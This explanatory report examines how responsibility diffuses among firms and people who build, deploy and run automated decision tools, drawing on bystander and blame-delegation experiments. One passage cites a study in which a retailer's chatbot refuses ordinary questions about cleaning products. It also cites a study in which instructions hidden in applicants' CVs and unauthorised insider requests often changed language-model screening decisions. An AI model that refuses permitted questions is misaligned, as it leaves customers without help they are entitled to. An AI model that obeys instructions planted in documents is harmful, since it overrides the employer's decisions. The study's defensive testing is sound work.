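# Diffusion of responsibility among developers, deployers and operators of automated decision systems

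## Who does what in an automated decision

Automated decision systems are computer programs that make decisions about people, or that score and sort people so that someone else can decide. Banks use them to judge loan applications, employers to sift job applications, and online platforms to choose which posts to show or remove. Usually one firm builds the model, another puts it into service, and a person runs it from day to day. Diffusion of responsibility is people's tendency to feel less responsible, and to act less readily, when others share the situation. Social psychologists first studied it among witnesses to emergencies. Writers on technology now also use the phrase for chains of firms, where they worry that everyone will rely on someone else to catch a faulty system.

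### The chain and its roles

In an invented example, a retailer wants to hire forty store managers and expects four thousand applications, so it buys a CV-screening tool from a software company. The tool uses a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to read and write text. The software company rents access to the model from a model company and adds instructions for reading a CV and scoring it out of 100. The retailer enters its job requirements and sets a cut-off of 70. The retailer's recruiter runs the applications through the tool, looks at those that clear the cut-off, and invites some of the applicants to interview.

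A developer is an organisation that builds a model or a decision tool, so this chain has two of them. The model company chooses the training data and decides when to release a new version. The software company picks the model, writes the instructions and designs what the recruiter sees on the screen. EU law calls a developer a "provider", and buyers often say "vendor". *Effective Accountability Along the AI Value Chain*, a policymakers' guide from the software trade group BSA, uses "integrator" for a firm that builds someone else's model into its own product. The retailer is the deployer because it uses the tool for its own decisions. It decides whether to use the tool, for which jobs and with what cut-off, and whether anyone looks at the rejected applications. The recruiter is the operator, who accepts, questions or overrides each result, as far as the retailer allows.

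The whole sequence of organisations is called the AI supply chain, and real chains can be longer. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) also includes suppliers of computing power, suppliers of data, and intermediaries that label data or monitor models for others.

The line between deployer and operator exists only if somebody builds it into the software. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, designed a screening system in which the organisation sets the job requirements, screening rules and permissions. An ordinary recruiter may ask for an assessment, but only a designated administrator may authorise an exception. In tests of language models without explicit controls, about 65% of requests to change a decision succeeded when they came from insiders who lacked that authority. Spelling out the user's permissions and keeping them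 separate from the text of the CV could cut that to 1%. For instructions that applicants had hidden in their own CVs, the success rate fell from about 96% to below 6%. Without such controls, a recruiter or even an applicant can exercise powers that the employer believes only it has.

A single firm can also hold more than one role. BSA gives the example of a cybersecurity company that writes monitoring software and then runs it on its own systems, which makes it both developer and deployer. In *AI tools in recruitment* (2024), the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), found a firm that had built a tool for grading written applications, ran it on behalf of client employers, and used it to choose its own staff. The US government's telecommunications agency, the NTIA, points out in *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024) that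 a deployer that fine-tunes a model (trains it further for its own purposes) is acting as a developer of the resulting system.

Sometimes the operator, rather than the deployer, decides to use a system. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) mentions anecdotal evidence that individual recruiters use language models to screen CVs without their employer's approval. The employer then needs to check a system that it does not know is in use.

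The operator can also have little real influence on the decision. For the ICO's *Recruitment rewired*, the regulator gathered evidence from more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026, and concluded that many were probably relying on decisions with no meaningful human involvement. According to the law firm Kingsley Napley, many of these employers believed they had a human in the loop when that person was only rubber-stamping the tool's output. The employers volunteered to talk and the ICO did not audit them, so the finding doesn't show how common the problem is among employers in general. It is still a good reason not to assume that a recruiter acts as a check on the tool just because she has a role in the process.

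### What counts as a fault

In this report, misalignment means any behaviour of a system that its makers, its users or lawmakers did not intend. Most of the faults that matter here are more mundane than an AI system pursuing its own goals, which is what the term often brings to mind.

Suppose the retailer's tool screens out older applicants, though nobody asked for this and each choice that led to it looks harmless by itself. The model gives slightly lower scores to CVs with long careers and old qualifications. The software company's instructions reward recent training, which widens the difference by a few points. Those few points put a 58-year-old with a score of 67 below the retailer's cut-off, so she is rejected and the recruiter never opens her file.

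Roy and colleagues tested four language models on 210 CVs for 14 job roles. When a model had to choose between two CVs, the order in which it received them significantly affected which one it picked, an effect no employer would want. Changing names to suggest a different race, ethnicity or caste made little or no difference.

Hopkins and colleagues describe a hypothetical automated system that refuses a loan and gives an explanation that omits the feature that led to the refusal. The applicant might spend a year raising her income when the deciding factor was, for example, the length of her credit history. The explanation would be faulty even if the refusal were correct.

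Online content moderation shows why the definition has to mention several parties' intentions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) describes moderation tools as built around the ideas of their developers, the developers' managers and their clients about which information is appropriate. Those ideas can conflict. For example, a platform might buy a filter against harassment and find that it removes posts in which victims quote the abuse they received, though the filter may be doing exactly what its developer trained it to do. Hopkins and colleagues give a similar example from retail, in which a shop's chatbot refuses ordinary questions about cleaning products or BB guns because the model provider's safety measures block those topics. The refusals are a fault for the shop, but the model provider has little reason to look for a problem because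 its safety measures are working.

### Diffusion, many hands and gaps

Three ideas get mixed up in discussions of such cases, and they need separate treatment because they call for different evidence.

Diffusion of responsibility is a psychological effect on what a person feels and does while there is still time to act. Darley and Latané (1968) introduced it in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* to explain why students who overheard a seizure were slower to report it when they thought others could hear it too. In the hiring chain, it occurs when a recruiter notices that hardly anyone over fifty reaches interview, assumes the software company has tested for that, and carries on.

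The problem of many hands is the practical difficulty of saying who was responsible for what when many people contributed to an outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to three deaths. Software errors, inadequate testing, a bad interface and poor follow-up of accident reports all played a part, and the investigators Leveson and Turner found it hard to blame any one person. The problem also applies to future duties. *Moral distance, AI, and the ethics of care* distinguishes finding who was at fault from deciding who must act when a task needs several people. An employer asking who ought to test a tool next month faces the second question.

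A responsibility gap is a moral problem that arises when something bad has happened and it seems that somebody should answer for it, yet it would be unfair to hold anyone responsible to the degree that the harm seems to demand. *Responsibility Gaps* (Da Silva, 2024) defines the gap as this kind of mismatch, so a gap can exist even where some people are partly to blame. Philosophers dispute whether such gaps exist.

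Diffusion of responsibility, the problem of many hands and a responsibility gap can each occur without the others. If the recruiter signed every rejection while thinking that checks were the vendor's job, responsibility diffused, but her signature on the record makes clear that she was responsible. If all four parties tested carefully and still missed the age fault, tracing it might take months even though nobody had reduced their effort. A responsibility gap can arise in a small group, and Da Silva points out that some of the classic examples involve committees of three. Making one named person responsible for a check should reduce diffusion, and good records help with the problem of many hands. Neither would close a true gap, because nobody could have known or done better.

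The literature does not distinguish diffusion of responsibility from the problem of many hands. Hopkins and colleagues list "diffused responsibility" among the harms of AI supply chains, by which they mean that no single organisation holds full accountability. The downstream firm blames a model update, the upstream firm blames how its customer integrated the model, and the result is what Hopkins and colleagues call a "nobody's fault" environment. This problem of many hands may well encourage people to check less, but describing it does not show that they do.

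Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, use "diffusion" in another sense, as a term of logic that doesn't depend on how anyone feels. They define an agent as responsible for an outcome if it had some action that would have prevented the outcome whatever the others did. In their example of diffusion, two factories stand on a river, and the fish die only if both pollute. If both do, both are responsible, because either could have saved the fish alone. In their example of a gap, a prisoner escapes execution only if a clemency board and the governor both support him. If both refuse, neither is responsible, because neither could have saved him alone. The examples are still useful because supply chains have both kinds of fault. Some stop as soon as any one party acts, and others stop only if two parties act together.

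### What it takes to catch a fault

To catch and correct a fault, a party must be able to see it, feel that looking for it is its job, gain something from finding it, and be able to fix it. These conditions resemble the steps Latané and Darley proposed for bystanders. As EBSCO's *Bystander intervention and social psychology* describes them, a bystander must notice an event, interpret it as an emergency and accept responsibility before helping. Gain is a separate condition here because firms have budgets, and checking that brings no benefit is easy to cut.

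Applied to the age fault in the invented case, the conditions might look like this:

| Party | Can it see the fault? | Does it feel that this is its job? | Does it gain from finding it? | Can it fix it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model company | No, it never sees the retailer's applicants | No, it regards hiring as its customers' business | Hardly | Partly, by retraining the model |
| Software company | Only if it runs tests with made-up CVs | Doubtful, if the contract leaves monitoring to the customer | Mixed: a better product, but an admitted defect | Yes, by rewriting its instructions |
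| Retailer | Yes, if it compares rejected with accepted applicants | Yes, on paper | Mixed: fewer legal claims, but the search costs money | Partly, by moving the cut-off or dropping the tool |
| Recruiter | Barely, she sees only those who passed | No, her job is to fill vacancies | No, it slows her down | One applicant at a time, if she may open rejected files |

No row has a clear yes in every column. Together, the parties have most of what they need, since the retailer has the data and the software company can make the repair, but they lack a reason to combine the two. NTIA therefore wants information to flow both ways, with developers telling deployers what a system is for and deployers reporting back on its actual effects.

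Contracts can set out who is responsible for what. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) recommends making the vendor responsible for the quality of the training data and for bias in the model, the deployer for configuration and monitoring, and the employer for training recruiters on when and how to override the tool. This would improve on some of the arrangements the ICO found, in which certain providers had tried to pass all responsibility for compliance to the employers who used their tools, usually under vague contracts. But dividing responsibility by component suits faults that lie within one component. The age fault arises from the combination of a small bias in the model, a preference in the instructions and a cut-off. Each party could meet its contractual obligations and the fault would still remain, unless the retailer's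 monitoring covered the applicants it rejected.

### Two questions instead of one

Dividing the work may lead each party to check less than a single owner would. Whether the chain as a whole is less likely to catch a fault is a separate question. Darley and Latané made the same distinction in 1968. They found that each onlooker was less likely to help when others were present, then asked "what of the victim?", since five onlookers are also five people who might help. If $n$ people each act with probability $p$, independently of one another, the chance that at least one acts is $1-(1-p)^n$.

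In a hypothetical example, a single firm that built, deployed and ran the tool would catch the age fault 60% of the time. If three parties divide the work and each checks less, independently catching the fault only 30% of the time, the probability that at least one catches it is $1-0.7^3$, or about 66%, slightly better than the single firm. If each party's rate drops to 20%, the combined rate is only 49%. The break-even point is about 26% per party. Evidence that everyone checks less is therefore not enough to show that more faults get through without knowing how much less they check.

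Independence is a strong assumption, though. If all three parties rely on the same test report from the software company, they will tend to miss the same faults, and in the extreme case three checks that each catch 30% of faults still catch only 30% together. Some parties also cannot detect certain faults. A recruiter who never sees the rejected applicants cannot notice who is missing, however conscientious she is. Without her, two independent checks at 30% catch 51%, which is again less than the single owner catches.

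## Why people act less when others could act

The worry that developers, deployers and operators will leave the checking to one another usually draws on research on emergencies. In 1964 a man murdered Kitty Genovese near her home in New York, and the *New York Times* reported that 38 witnesses had watched without helping, an account that later researchers have questioned. Darley and Latané suspected that each witness's knowledge that others were watching mattered more than the apathy and city life that commentators blamed at the time.

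A person who witnesses an emergency might hold back when others are present for three reasons. The pressure to help is shared, she will bear only part of the blame if nobody helps, and someone else may already have called the police, in which case her own call adds nothing. A recruiter who notices that hardly anyone over fifty reaches interview could reason the same way about the software company that built her screening tool. The third reason can apply even if she cares as much as she would alone. Game theorists study it as the volunteer's dilemma, in which helping is a burden and one helper is enough.

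### The seizure experiment

Students at New York University each sat alone in a small room and talked over an intercom about the problems of college life. Each believed that one, two or five other students were on the line, but all the other voices were recordings. Only one microphone worked at a time. Early on, one of the recorded speakers mentioned that he was prone to seizures. On his next turn he began to stammer, asked for help, choked and went quiet. An assistant was waiting down the hall. The experimenter timed how long the real student took to leave the room, and ended the session after six minutes.

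| People who could apparently hear the victim | Participants | Reported before his voice cut off | Average response time | Chance that at least one person reports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds | 85% |
| 2 | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds | 86% |
| 5 | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds | 84% |

The last column shows the chance that at least one person helps, calculated from the reporting rates with the formula $1-(1-p)^n$, which Darley and Latané also applied to various moments in the emergency. With two bystanders it gives $1-0.38^2$, and with five $1-0.69^5$. For five people to match one person at 85%, each needs about a 32% chance of acting, and 31% of the students acted. Each student was far less likely to act than a lone bystander, yet the victim was about as likely to get help.

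The match is partly luck, because the 31% represents four students out of thirteen. One student more or fewer would have changed the figure for a group of five to 91% or 73%, respectively. The groups are also hypothetical, because each participant was the only real bystander.

In the seizure experiment, about half of the lone bystanders had responded after 45 seconds, but none of those who believed four others were listening had. By the end of the session, every lone bystander had reported the seizure, compared with 62% of those in the largest group. If five people each had an independent 62% chance of reporting it, all five would fail to do so less than 1% of the time, so having more bystanders mainly delayed help. Delay also matters with a hiring tool, which keeps rejecting people until somebody steps in.

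The claim that students felt less responsible is an inference from their behaviour, which is what the experiment measured. When the experimenters asked afterwards, students in the larger groups said they had been aware of the others but that this hadn't affected what they did. If people can't tell that the presence of others is slowing them down, asking a compliance manager whether she relies on the vendor's checks may not reveal much.

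Whether the other bystander was supposedly a premedical student who had worked in emergency wards also made no detectable difference. This is weak evidence that people do not defer to experts, because only five students were in that condition and fetching an assistant takes no medical skill. Testing a language model for age bias does take skill, so a recruiter has more reason to leave it to the software company.

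### Whether anyone helps

Researchers have since repeated the finding many times. Fischer, Krueger and colleagues (2011), in *The Bystander-Effect*, combined 105 effect sizes from more than 7,700 participants and found that the presence of others reduced an individual's helping by 0.35 standard deviations. By a standard conversion, that is equivalent to a fall in the share of people who help from 60% to about 44%. The seizure experiment's fall from 85% to 31% is about 1.4 standard deviations, four times the average, but it compared one bystander with five, and many other studies used smaller groups.

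If the typical fall measured in the laboratory carried over to the hypothetical hiring chain, the chain would still catch the age fault more often than a single owner. The single owner caught it 60% of the time. Three independent parties would catch it about 83% of the time if each had a 44% chance, and they would need only about 26% each to match the single owner. Nobody knows whether an effect measured on bystanders is the same size in a compliance department.

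The drop is much bigger in some situations. Fischer and colleagues found that the effect was weaker when people perceived danger, when a perpetrator was present and when helping risked physical harm. They suggest that people recognise a dangerous emergency faster and react more strongly. According to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, participants in an earlier experiment by Fischer and three co-authors witnessed a man becoming violent towards a woman. When the man was small and skinny, 50% of those sitting alone went to help, compared with 6% of those sitting with another supposed participant. When he was large, the figures were 44% and 40%.

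If two bystanders acted independently at those rates, the woman facing the large man would get help 64% of the time, more often than with a lone bystander. The woman facing the small man would get help only 12% of the time, down from 50% with a lone bystander. The age fault looks more like the second case, because a rejected applicant gets a polite email and nobody at the retailer sees her read it.

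Whether someone gets help also depends on whether bystanders can see one another. *Revisiting the issue of safety in numbers* (Stalder, 2008) corrected a small arithmetical error in a 1981 review by Latané and Nida. When bystanders knew of one another but couldn't see or talk to each other, at least one person helped in 89% of groups, while 82% of lone bystanders helped. When they could see each other, help was less likely from groups than from lone bystanders on the review's original test, though Stalder did not find that help became less likely as groups grew.

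People who watch others do nothing may conclude that nothing is wrong, or may fear looking foolish. Bystanders who are separated from each other face neither influence, only diffusion of responsibility. Stalder concludes that diffusion alone may be too weak to cancel out the advantage of having more people who could help. The 89% is a calculation that assumes independence, but Stalder found the same pattern in three studies of online requests for help, two of which used real groups. The more people received a request, the less likely each was to help, and the more likely the sender was to get help from someone.

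Firms in a supply chain are partly separated from one another. A retailer rarely watches its software company run tests, but it does see the company keep selling the tool and other retailers keep buying it, and it may take this as a sign that somebody has checked the tool. Its position is closer to that of a person in a crowd where nobody moves, which is less favourable to action than being separated from the others.

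In *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues coded 219 security-camera recordings of real public disputes in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, from heated arguments to serious violence. In 90.9% of them, at least one bystander tried to calm things down or help the victim. Each additional bystander raised the odds that someone would step in by about 10%. On average, 16 bystanders were present and just under four stepped in, so roughly three quarters did not.

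Philpot and colleagues did not test whether each person would have been more likely to act alone, so their results don't contradict the laboratory studies. They counted mild acts such as a calming gesture as help, and their footage came mostly from nightlife and business districts. They also counted everyone except the two main opponents as a bystander, which presumably includes friends of the people fighting. The study is good evidence that someone can be likely to help even when each bystander is unlikely to. It is weaker evidence about hiring software, because a street fight is loud, visible and clearly an emergency.

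### Losing the feeling of control

Other experiments study people's sense of agency, the feeling of causing and controlling what happens, which is closely related to feeling responsible for it. Psychologists can ask people to rate this feeling, or measure it indirectly by asking them to estimate the time between an action and its effect. People tend to perceive that gap as shorter than it is when the action is deliberate. Many researchers interpret a shorter estimate as a sign of a stronger sense of agency, though others think it merely reflects a belief that one event caused the other.

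Beyer, Sidarus and colleagues (2018), in *Losing Control in Social Situations*, had people press a button to stop a balloon from inflating until it burst. Participants lost 1 to 30 points if they stopped it and 80 to 99 if it burst. In half the rounds a co-player could stop the balloon instead, and the participant would then lose nothing, but if neither acted, both would lose the points for a burst balloon. The co-player was a computer program that usually left the participant to stop the balloon. Beyer and colleagues analysed only rounds in which the participant had stopped the balloon, so there was no doubt about who had acted. The 20 participants tested in a brain scanner still rated their control about half a point lower, on an eight-point scale, when the co-player could have acted.

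The drop in the feeling of control was about the same whether participants had lost many points or few, so it was not an excuse for bad results. Beyer and colleagues think wondering what the other player will do makes the decision harder and so weakens the feeling of control. Activity in one brain region associated with thinking about other people rose in the shared rounds and was higher when people felt less control, but a statistical test did not show that this activity explained the drop. In an earlier experiment, the team also found a weaker brain response to the results of shared rounds, which may mean that people paid less attention to the results of their actions.

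Fewer balloons burst when participants played with a co-player, even though participants felt less in control and acted somewhat less often. An average of 10.2 balloons burst in 30 rounds alone, compared with 6.0 in 30 shared rounds. Participants stopped about 20 balloons alone and 17 in shared rounds, where the co-player stopped about 7. Part of the drop from 20 to 17 must reflect the co-player stopping some balloons first.

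In a supply chain, one party often sets the rule and another applies it. Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard (2018), in *Only giving orders?*, studied a starker version of this arrangement with 36 women in groups of three, who took turns as commander, agent and victim. The agent pressed one of two keys, one of which gave the victim a painful electric shock and earned the agent five cents. In some rounds the agent chose freely. In others the commander told the agent which key to press, and the commander and agent each earned five cents for a shock.

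The women rated their responsibility at 89% when they chose freely as agents, 81.5% when they gave the orders and 41% when they followed them. Compared with free choice, the rating was 48 percentage points lower for the agent who pressed the key under orders and 7.5 points lower for the commander. The ratings for the commander and the agent under orders add up to more than 100%, so the women did not rate responsibility as if they were dividing a fixed amount.

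On the indirect measure, agents estimated a longer delay between key press and outcome under orders than when choosing freely (487 against 437 milliseconds), which suggests a weaker sense of agency. Commanders' estimates were almost the same whether they gave the orders or just watched (477 and 475 milliseconds). By this measure, neither the commanders nor the agents under orders felt that they had caused the shock. The ratings deserve more weight here because they concern responsibility directly, while the meaning of the time estimates is disputed. The ratings suggest that a recruiter told to apply a cut-off of 70 will feel much less responsible for the rejections than the manager who set it, and that the manager will still feel responsible. Economists have used delegation games to study how much outsiders blame each party, which is a separate question.

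### When the partner is a machine

The recruiter shares her work with software as well as with other people. Le, Burke and Bayliss (2026), in *Working with an Online Artificial Partner Enhances Implicit and Reduces Explicit Sense*, tested whether an on-screen partner has the same effect. Participants had to stop a growing circle before it turned red, either alone or with "Bobby", an artificial partner with a smiling face that could also stop it. The 123 participants rated their control at 68.7 alone and 63.5 with Bobby, on a scale from 1 to 100. In a second experiment with 102 people, the ratings were 71.6 alone and 62.0 with Bobby. When Bobby could only watch, the rating was 69.7, not significantly different from working alone. The drop therefore seems to depend on the partner being able to act.

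Participants also stopped the circle less often with Bobby, in about two thirds of rounds compared with more than four fifths alone. This is not clear evidence of slacking, because the program let Bobby step in on up to 30% of rounds. Contrary to the ratings, the time estimates suggested a stronger sense of agency with Bobby. Le and colleagues propose that people track their own actions more closely when they need to tell them apart from a partner's. The researchers had also done a good deal to make Bobby seem like somebody. Dolan (2026), in *The bystander effect applies to virtual agents, new psychology research shows*, quotes them as saying that Bobby would supposedly feel "sad" if nobody stopped the circle. A CV-screening tool that displays a score out of 100 may not seem like a partner at all.

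Evidence from robots is mixed. Ciardo et al. (2020), in *Attribution of intentional agency towards robots reduces ones own sense of agency*, found that a robot lowered people's sense of control as much as a human partner did, while an air pump with the same effect on the task did not. They concluded that people must see the machine as acting intentionally for this to happen. But in the thesis *The sense of agency when working with human and robotic partners*, people reported less control when working with any partner, even a preprogrammed computer.

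Studies of robotic arms have found both results. *The Effect of Anthropomorphism on Diffusion or Responsibility in HRI* (Tuvo, Ricciardelli and Ciardo, 2023) found that an arm, a humanoid robot and a human all lowered agency ratings by similar amounts. *Diffusion of Responsibility in HRI* (Ciardo, Fava and colleagues, 2026) used a similar balloon task with an arm called Ned2 and found that participants felt *more* responsible for bad outcomes than when they played alone, although the two teams had members in common. Perhaps people can feel less control over a result and still feel more answerable for it, in which case the two studies may have measured different things. It is too early to assume that giving a recruiter an automated tool makes her feel less responsible.

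How partners work together may affect the sense of agency more than what kind of partners they are. In their 2020 review, *Social Agency as a continuum*, Silver, Tatler and colleagues argue that close cooperation strengthens the sense of agency, while acting alongside someone without a common plan weakens it. If so, a recruiter who tests the tool together with the software company may feel more agency than one who only knows that the company could be testing it.

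### From bystanders to firms

The students in the seizure experiment had minutes to decide, and those who stayed in their rooms were distressed. Many had trembling hands and sweating palms, and Darley and Latané thought they were still torn about what to do. Hortensius and de Gelder (2018) suggest that other bystanders increase a person's distress, which triggers avoidance and freezing. If they are right, the classic experiments have little to do with an employer that fails to order a bias audit. But people in an office could still assume, without any panic, that somebody else has probably dealt with the problem.

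Relationships among bystanders also affect whether they act. Levine and Crowther (2008) found in *The Responsive Bystander* that larger groups discouraged strangers from intervening in street violence but encouraged friends to intervene. Firms in a supply chain are neither strangers nor friends, but they have contracts that can say who must test the tool. They can also ask each other whether anyone has tested it, which the students on the intercom could not do. A shared record showing that nobody has yet compared rejected with accepted applicants would remove the excuse that someone else has probably done it. A vague clause that makes the vendor responsible for "compliance" could strengthen that excuse.

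More time would not necessarily lead people to act. In the seizure experiment, nobody who had failed to report the seizure in the first three minutes reported it in the remaining three. The recruiter has a new chance to notice the hiring tool's fault with every batch of applications, but if she believes the software company handles such faults, she will probably still believe it next month.

The firms face two difficulties that the students did not. Every student heard the seizure, but someone has to look for the age fault before anyone can ask who should fix it. Any one student could also get help for the victim, whereas a proper repair in the hiring chain may require both firms to act, because the retailer has the data on rejected applicants and the software company can rewrite the instructions. If each firm acts independently 62% of the time, the rate for students with one fellow bystander,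 both will act only 38% of the time. A single owner who acted as often as a lone bystander would make the repair 85% of the time.

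## How delegating a decision shifts blame

An employer that feels fully responsible for its hiring tool may still prefer to leave an awkward choice to a vendor, because it expects outsiders to blame the vendor if the choice turns out badly. Economists study this kind of blame in games played for real money, in which players who lose out can pay to punish the people they hold responsible.

### Passing on an unfair choice

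In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) put students in Zurich into anonymous groups of four with 20 points to share, each worth about $2.40. One student, called the dictator, could choose a fair split of 5 points each or an unfair split that gave 9 points each to the dictator and a second student, the delegate, and 1 point each to the other two. The dictator could also pass the choice to the delegate, who then had to make it. After the split, one of the other two could give up a point to take up to seven points away from the rest of the group. The table shows the average punishment after an unfair split.

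| Who chose the unfair split | Taken from the dictator | Taken from the delegate | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The dictator | 4.27 | 0.75 | 5.02 |
| The delegate, after the dictator passed on the choice | 1.31 | 3.96 | 5.27 |

By delegating, the dictator avoided about 70% of the punishment. The total hardly changed, because the delegate received the punishment that the dictator avoided. A delegate who chose unfairly lost almost as many points as a dictator who did so directly. This is somewhat reassuring for anyone who fears that nobody in a chain will be blamed, but only if the person who makes the final decision can do something about the harm.

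When the losers could punish, 56% of dictators delegated, compared with 17% in a version without punishment. Delegating earned the most, averaging 5.93 points against 4.80 for choosing fairly and 4.73 for choosing unfairly. When other students played ten rounds, delegation rose from 53% in the first five to 66% in the last five, and the losers still punished mainly the delegate.

Delegation did not clearly leave recipients worse off, though. When punishment was possible, 61% of groups got the fair split if the dictator could delegate and 63% if he could not. These rates were similar because most delegates chose fairly. Without punishment, 20% got the fair split with delegation and 35% without it. Each figure comes from only about 35 groups, so a moderate effect in either direction could have gone unnoticed.

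To explain how the losers divided the blame, Bartling and Fischbacher propose a measure of responsibility. It asks how much each player's move raised the probability of the unfair result, and gives each player a share of the total rise. Let $P_0$ be the probability that an observer would assign to the unfair split before anyone moves, and $P_1$ the probability after the dictator delegates. Once the delegate chooses the unfair split, the probability is 1. The dictator's share is then

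$$\frac{P_1-P_0}{1-P_0}$$

if delegating raised the probability, and zero if it did not. The delegate bears the rest. Suppose the observer starts at 30% and moves to 40% when the dictator delegates. The dictator has added 10 percentage points and the delegate 60, so the dictator bears one seventh of the responsibility, or about 14%.

This measure accounted for 42% of the variation in punishment, compared with 21% for a measure based on how unequal the result was and 29% for one based on how unkind each player's choice was. But it underestimates the blame placed on dictators who delegate. Given what people expected the players to do, it assigns a delegating dictator about 2% of the responsibility, while the actual dictators received 25% of the punishment, probably because they could have guaranteed the fair split themselves and chose not to.

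In another version, the dictator could pass the choice only to a computerised die, which had a 40% chance of picking the unfair split. When it did, the losers took 2.98 points from the dictator, compared with 4.64 when the dictator had chosen the unfair split. Delegating to the die therefore shifted some blame away from the dictator, but much less than delegating to a person did.

### An intermediary with no fair option

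The delegates in Zurich could have chosen fairly, so the losers had good reason to blame them. Oexl and Grossman removed the delegate's fair option in *Shifting the Blame when Delegating to a Powerless Intermediary*, a chapter of Oexl's thesis. Their dictator could split $20 equally among four people or choose one of two unfair splits. Both unfair splits gave the dictator and an intermediary $9 each, and they differed only in which of the other two players received $2 and which got nothing. If the dictator delegated, the intermediary could choose only between the unfair splits.

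The losers still took less from a dictator who delegated ($1.92 on average) than from one who chose unfairly ($2.58). Delegation raised the intermediary's punishment from $0.95 to $1.72. It cut the dictator's punishment by about a quarter, much less than in Zurich, which suggests that blame shifts more easily to someone who had a real choice. When the intermediary could only press a button that made a computer pick one of the unfair splits, his punishment barely rose, from $1.06 to $1.20.

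Bartling and Fischbacher's measure cannot explain why the losers blamed the intermediary. Once the dictator had delegated, an unfair result was certain, so the intermediary could not have made it more likely and, by that measure, should have received none of the blame. The losers apparently gave some weight to who made the last choice, even when that choice could not help them. A recruiter is in a similar position when choosing between two shortlists drawn up by a tool that has already removed the older applicants.

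About a third of the dictators chose an unfair split themselves, although delegating would have earned them more. Oexl and Grossman suggest that handing a harmful act to someone else may feel wrong in itself. In *Shifting blame?*, Garofalo and Rott had either the decision maker or a spokesperson tell the losers about an unfair decision. When blame could be shifted, the losers punished both people more often and more heavily if the spokesperson delivered the news. An employer that makes a decision but has someone else announce it may therefore attract more blame.

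A supply chain often has more than two links, which makes it less clear who will be blamed. In an earlier experiment by Bartling and others, three people chose in turn between an equal and an unequal split, and the pivotal person, whose choice settled the result, received the most punishment. Kraus (2026), in *Responsibility Attribution Under Institutional Variation*, ran an extended version with 270 participants and found that the first person to choose the unequal split was punished most instead. The new version preselected one of the options and assigned some roles by school grades, which may have changed whom people blamed. Outsiders would blame the developer that released a biased tool if the first mover attracts the most blame, but the employer that put it into use if the pivotal person does.

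### When refusing would change nothing

People can also excuse themselves in advance because somebody else would do the same thing anyway. Andrew Fastow, the chief financial officer who helped hide Enron's losses, later said that if he had refused, "they would have just found another CFO", though he added that this did not excuse him. *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (Falk, Neuber and Szech, 2019) quotes him and tests the same reasoning on 252 people, mostly students.

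In one condition, each participant decided alone whether to receive €10 and have a healthy young mouse killed, or receive nothing and let it live. In the other, groups of eight decided about eight mice, with everyone choosing at the same time. Each person who agreed to the killing received €10, and if even one person agreed, all eight mice died. The mice were surplus laboratory animals that would all have died without the experiment, but participants learned this only afterwards.

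Of those who decided alone, 46.0% agreed to the killing, compared with 58.6% of those in groups. In the group condition, every mouse died.

The group rule explains most of the extra deaths. Even if people in groups had agreed only as often as people on their own, all eight members would have refused in $0.54^8$ of groups, or 0.7%. The evidence that people behaved worse in groups is that they agreed more often, by 12.6 percentage points. This rise may understate the effect, because a person in a group was risking eight mice for the same €10.

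Falk and colleagues explain the rise with a simple rule. Let the €10 be worth 1 to a participant, let $c$ be the moral cost to her of the mice's deaths, and let $p$ be the chance, as she sees it, that she is pivotal because the other seven all refuse. If she takes the money, the mice certainly die and she ends up with $1-c$. If she refuses, they live with probability $p$ and die anyway with probability $1-p$, so she can expect $-(1-p)c$. Someone who weighs only consequences takes the money if

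$$1-c \geq -(1-p)c, \quad \text{which simplifies to} \quad c \leq \frac{1}{p}.$$

Suppose the deaths would trouble her as much as losing €30, so that $c=3$. If she decides alone, she is certain to be pivotal, so the threshold is 1 and she refuses. If she is in a group and thinks there is a 25% chance that all the others will refuse, the threshold rises to 4 and she takes the money. Taking it leaves her €20 worse off, while refusing would leave her €22.50 worse off on average because the mice would probably die anyway.

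About half the participants in groups put their chance of being pivotal at 10% or less, and those who gave lower estimates were more likely to take the money. In a later version of the experiment, outsiders with no stake in the decision gave similar estimates, which is evidence against the idea that participants might have convinced themselves refusal was futile because they wanted the €10. The true chance was about 0.2%, so most people overestimated their influence. Among participants who were sure that refusing would make no difference, 17.9% still refused, presumably on principle.

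The later version replaced the mice with a donation to a charity for children with cancer. Of the participants deciding alone, 39.7% kept €10 for themselves instead of giving the charity €15. In groups of eight, where one selfish choice cancelled a donation of €120, 58.3% took the money. When the groups played again, the share rose to 70.8%, while people deciding alone behaved much as before.

In another 30 groups, members made the charity choice one at a time, and each could see the earlier choices. Overall, 72.1% took the money, and only two groups preserved the donation. Of the 153 people whose turn came after someone had already cancelled the donation, 145 took the money, which by then cost the charity nothing. Of the 87 who found the donation intact, 28 (32%) took the money, slightly below the rate among people who decided alone.

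People seem to have held back at first because they knew the harm was still avoidable, but this did not last. In the second round, about half of those who found the donation intact took the money. Among those who went first, the share who took the money rose from 43.3% to 76.7%, probably because most had learned that someone later in the sequence would cancel the donation anyway.

### One wrongdoer or one careful party

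In these experiments, one wrongdoer is enough to cause the harm. A vendor faces the same situation if it suspects that its tool screens out older applicants but believes a competitor would sell the retailer an equally bad one. The more competitors there are, the less likely one vendor's refusal to sell is to protect anyone.

Checking works the opposite way, because one careful party is enough to prevent the harm if it can make the repair alone. Suppose each of eight parties independently does the right thing 41.4% of the time, the rate at which people in the mouse groups refused. They would prevent the harm less than 0.1% of the time if all eight had to do the right thing, but 98.6% of the time if one were enough.

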